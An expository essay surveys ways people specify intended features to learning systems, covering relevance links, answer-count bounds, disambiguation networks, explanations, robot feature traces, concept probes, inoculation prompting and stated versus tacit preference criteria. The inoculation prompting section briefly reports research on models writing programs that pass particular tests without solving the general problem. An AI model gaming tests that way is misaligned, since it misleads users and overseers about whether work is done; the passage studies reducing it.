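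In 1994, Oblinger and DeJong's *Dynamic-Bias Induction* proposed a weaker statement called a relevance link. For example, the position of the accelerator is relevant to a car's speed but does not determine it, because the gear, the brakes and the slope matter too. A person can supply one link at a time without knowing the full list. Links also form chains, so anything relevant to speed is also relevant to whatever speed affects, and one set of links can serve many concepts. But long chains presumably exclude very little. For example, rain affects grip, grip affects speed, and speed affects who gets a fine, so rain becomes relevant to fines.

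Oblinger and DeJong also say that for any method of this kind, the knowledge must be easier to supply than a definition of the concept. Otherwise, the person might as well give the definition.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose that a learner has narrowed the possibilities to $k$ rules and a person will identify the right one by answering yes-or-no questions. After $m$ answers there are at most $2^m$ different sequences of answers. If two rules led to the same sequence, the learner could not tell which was right, so each rule needs a sequence of its own. Therefore $2^m \ge k$, or

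$$m \ge \log_2 k.$$

In the worst case, every method needs at least this many answers, even if each question depends on the previous answers. A label counts as an answer too, because it answers the question "is this a member?"

A learner needs at least two yes-or-no answers to pick out one of the four rules that fit the red cubes and blue balls. An unbiased learner with five yes-or-no features needs at least 32. If the learner knows that exactly two of the five features matter, there are ten possible pairs. Four answers identify the pair and four labelled blocks then settle the concept, so the learner needs eight answers instead of 32.

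The same calculation shows that Gordon and Desjardins's engineer, who tagged 50 relevant features out of 200, worked efficiently. There are about $4.5 \times 10^{47}$ ways to choose 50 features from 200, so even a learner given the number 50 in advance would need at least 159 answers to identify them. Tagging the features one by one takes 200.

The learner can't always manage with the minimum number of answers. Suppose each of $k$ rules accepts only one kind of block, and no two accept the same kind. If the learner can only ask about blocks, each "no" removes one rule, and it may need $k-1$ answers. The person could help more by answering questions about groups of rules, but only if they can recognise the right rule from its description.

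In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn produced the candidates with a single neural network that had several outputs, in a method called *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Training required every output to fit the labelled examples and pushed the outputs to disagree about unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled blocks included red balls and blue cubes, one output might sort by shape and another by colour. A person then labelled a few of the cases on which the outputs disagreed, and the learner kept the output that matched those labels. The method could find a usable rule even when an incidental feature matched every training label.

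This method needs unlabelled cases in which the features predict different labels, and the intended rule has to be among the outputs. Two outputs may be enough for shape and colour, but photographs have many incidental features, and the outputs could differ in ways that nobody cares about.

### Explanations attached to examples

People usually give reasons as well as answers when they teach. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested whether reasons help a neural network learn, using an artificial task that let them control what each explanation contained.

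Each example was a list of 20 whole numbers. The first number was an index linked to two pairs of numbers, such as (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the second number showed which pair mattered. The label was 1 when the list contained more copies of that pair's first number than of its second, so if the pair was (80, 40), the list needed more 80s than 40s. An explanation gave the index and both pairs. For each new list, a search program found explanations from earlier examples, and the network received them as input together with the list.

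With 5,000 examples, a network without explanations was right about 62% of the time, while one that could look up explanations was right more than 98% of the time. Even with 50,000 examples, a network without explanations reached only 87%.

Hase and Bansal then made the two comparisons agree in every training example, so that a list with more 80s than 40s also had more 17s than 27s. In the test lists, the comparisons agreed only half the time. The search program always found the right explanations, and in one version these contained only the pair that mattered, but accuracy was still about 75%. A network would score 75% by answering 1 whenever either comparison was positive, which corresponds to the rule "red or a cube", or by always using the first pair. In both cases, the explanations had not led it to the right feature.

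The network had to learn what the explanations meant from the same examples. Since the two comparisons always gave the same answer in training, the network could not learn from any example that an explanation identified one of them as relevant. Explanations that contained only the relevant pair failed even when the comparisons varied independently. Hase and Bansal suggest that the network treated the pair as just two more numbers at the end of a list. They conclude that an explanation can help a model choose between comparisons that fit the examples equally well only if the model can already interpret the explanation.

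Hase and Bansal found that explanations written by people brought no significant improvement on three sets of real sentences. The largest gain was 0.63 percentage points, within the margin of error, whereas doubling the examples in the same set from 5,000 to 10,000 gained 1.28 points. One explanation was "Not all babies are blonde", which is a good reason for one label but of little use for a sentence on another subject, such as trains. Hase and Bansal list six conditions for success, including that explanations are relevant to other cases and that the model can easily find the relevant ones.

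They expected language models to learn from their general training text how to interpret explanations, and this has largely happened. Even the GPT-3 models that Chenglei Si and colleagues tested in 2023 often switched to the intended feature when an instruction named it, and researchers now routinely have models judge whole documents by written criteria. The explanation then works because earlier learning has already connected its words to the features.

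### Demonstrating a single feature

A robot that cannot follow a description may still be able to learn a feature from a person who moves its arm. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants a robot to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. If the person guides the arm along a suitable path, the robot could conclude that they like curved paths or want the cup upright.

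The person therefore teaches distance from the laptop separately. They hold the arm directly above the laptop and move it away, then repeat this in other directions. Bobu and colleagues call each such movement a *feature trace*. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of a trace and falls steadily along it. It learns a function $\phi$ that gives each position $s$ a number, and treats the probability that the feature is stronger at $s$ than at $s'$ as

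$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to give earlier positions in a trace higher values than later ones. The average trace contained 31 recorded positions, which gives $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ comparisons from one movement. After teaching each feature, the person demonstrates the whole task a few times to show how much each one matters.

When an expert taught the features on a real arm, the robot learned what the person wanted more accurately than it did with a standard method that used only demonstrations of the whole task. For a task with three features, the expert provided at most ten traces per feature and three demonstrations, while the standard method used 30 demonstrations. The advantage was smaller when only the height above the table mattered.

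The researchers also recruited 12 novices, all with technical backgrounds, to teach features in a simulator with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' version of it still gave better results than the standard method. When the robot had to learn every feature from them, there was no reliable improvement. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because the standard method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

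Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people would notice on their own which feature a robot was missing. Some features, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to demonstrate.

Even a lesson about one feature can be ambiguous. The robot's input included both positions and orientations, and incidental correlations between them made it surprisingly difficult to learn from both. The researchers therefore trained each feature on positions alone or orientations alone, so they had to decide which part of the input was relevant to a feature before teaching it.

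### Looking for a feature inside a network

A network trained on many photographs may already represent a feature such as "horse". If so, people need only point it out. They usually do this by showing the network pictures with and without horses, recording the activity of its internal units, and fitting a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to that activity. The probe gives a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers take to be the network's representation of horses. They can then measure how much the network's decisions depend on that direction.

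Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested what such probes learn. They trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, using 50 pictures that contained each concept and 50 that did not. The probes were right 81% of the time on new pictures. For each concept, the researchers then collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to tell these from other pictures without the concept. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. The second probes were still right 74% of the time when tested on the original concepts.

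The two probes also had similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that often appear with the concept, such as roads and vegetation for cars. This may overstate the case, because the pictures for the second probe were selected by the first, which had been trained on pictures of horses. If the first probe misclassified cows as horses, the second could have learned to detect legs rather than pasture.

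A more direct test involved cutting out the object and putting it on a random background. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, little better than guessing. The altered pictures must have looked odd, which could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. The probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there shows that the scene is outdoors.

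Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also gave some probes the outline of the object in each training picture. These probes relied less on the background, scoring 63% on ordinary pictures and 59% on altered ones. But an outline shows where a car is, not which of its properties make it a car, and the "car" probe trained this way seemed to respond to shiny metal. Someone who uses labelled pictures to tell a network which feature they mean therefore faces the original problem again.

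### Naming the unwanted trait

With language models, people can name the feature in words. In 2025, two groups of researchers proposed naming the feature they did *not* want the model to learn, a method they called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the prompt includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Afterwards, people use the model without that instruction.

In an experiment by Daniel Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later tended to answer in English but in capitals. Training probably had little effect on the model's choice of language because the instruction was already enough to produce Spanish, whereas nothing in the prompt accounted for the capitals. Nevan Wichers and colleagues applied the same idea to programs written to pass particular tests without solving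 the general problem. Models instructed to write such programs during training wrote fewer of them when the instruction was removed.

The two traits in the Spanish experiment always occurred together, like red and cube, and one sentence was enough to separate them. Hase and Bansal's explanations had failed in a similar situation, but here the model had already learned what "Spanish" meant. The method works only if someone has noticed the unwanted trait and the model can produce it on request. Because training has the model produce the trait in response to an instruction, a similar instruction may still bring it back afterward.

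### How much of a preference people can put into words

People often agree about which stories are gripping or which proofs are elegant without being able to say why. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how far stated criteria can account for such judgements. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on jokes, decisions to accept papers and a news site's front-page choices. From these they made 42 tasks in seven fields, each requiring a prediction of which texts people had favoured.

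For every task, automatic methods proposed criteria, such as "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" for stories. A language model scored each text on each criterion, or a program did so where that was possible. The researchers then compared a model that predicted people's choices from these scores with a full model that also learned directly from the texts. As with the pneumonia networks, the score measures how well a model ranks, and guessing scores 0.5. The share that the criteria capture is

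$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{score}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share was 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%.

| Field | Share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture |
|---|---|
| Software | at least 85% overall; 72% to 92% in single tasks |
| Mathematics | at least 85% overall; 74% to 92% in single tasks |
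| Journalism | at least 85% |
| Law and policy | at least 85% |
| Humour | about 85% for votes on jokes |
| Fiction | 61% to 66%; 57% for votes on stories, but all of it for "best of" lists |
| Academic peer review | 61% to 66%; 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance, 58% for citations |

A share of 85% compares the criteria with the full model, so it does not show that people can state 85% of what they like. If the full model scored only 0.6, the criteria would need to score just 0.585 to reach 85%, and both models could be missing most of what people respond to.

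Criteria that a program can check captured much less, as little as 13% in some tasks. Even in mathematics, correctness checks hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept. Written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" did better. Criteria generally captured most when an editor or jury had picked a few winners, and least when many people had voted.

Adding criteria soon brings little benefit. For the votes on stories, eight criteria scored 0.607 and 144 scored 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would never raise the score above 0.668. These scores correspond to shares of 37%, 57% and just under 58%. Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and described what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, a twist and novelty, but attempts to name what was missing closed very little of the gap.

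### What is lost when stated criteria choose

Spangher and colleagues studied sets of competing texts from which people had chosen, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model was more likely than the criteria to pick a text that people had favoured. The difference was 17 percentage points for citations, 7 for accepted answers in mathematics and 6 for votes on stories.

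They also collected responses to prompts from language models and people, then ranked them with both the full model and the criteria model. On average, the full model's top response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the criteria model's top response was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top response was a scene full of dialogue with rising tension and a payoff, while the full model's was a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice. Each model ranked the other's top response about tenth out of 22.

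Choosing stories by the criteria therefore loses more on the full model's score than choosing by the full model loses on the criteria. This is partly to be expected, because the full model's score could reflect other qualities as well as the criteria. Nobody asked readers which of these stories they preferred, so it is uncertain how much the loss would matter to them. The researchers also only ranked finished texts. Training a model to satisfy the criteria might make the loss larger, since training can push much harder towards a high score than choosing among 22 stories does.

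The estimates depend on several assumptions. One is that the search found nearly all the useful criteria. If the last round of searching raised the score by $G$, and the chance that the next proposal would be new is $\mu$, the researchers put the value of everything still undiscovered at no more than

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and one proposal in five was new, the criteria not yet found could add at most 0.001. This limit holds only if the search tends to find the most valuable criteria early. When the researchers cut their searches short at 30 different points, the later gains stayed within the limit each time. But no expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might think of something the automatic methods would never propose.

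The estimates also depend on the language model that applies the criteria. One of the best criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking whether people will like the joke. A model can score this only by using what it has already learned about people's taste, so the 85% figure for jokes probably overstates how well anyone has explained what makes them funny. People who apply written criteria also need a shared understanding of the words. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

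Finally, the researchers had to decide which features should count as part of the preference. They removed the influence of features they considered spurious, such as the time of day a text was posted, and used a language model to judge whether a feature reflected a text's quality or only its circumstances. In some tasks they also held length, topic or genre constant. A reader who likes long horror stories could easily say so, but an estimate that holds length and genre constant leaves that preference out.
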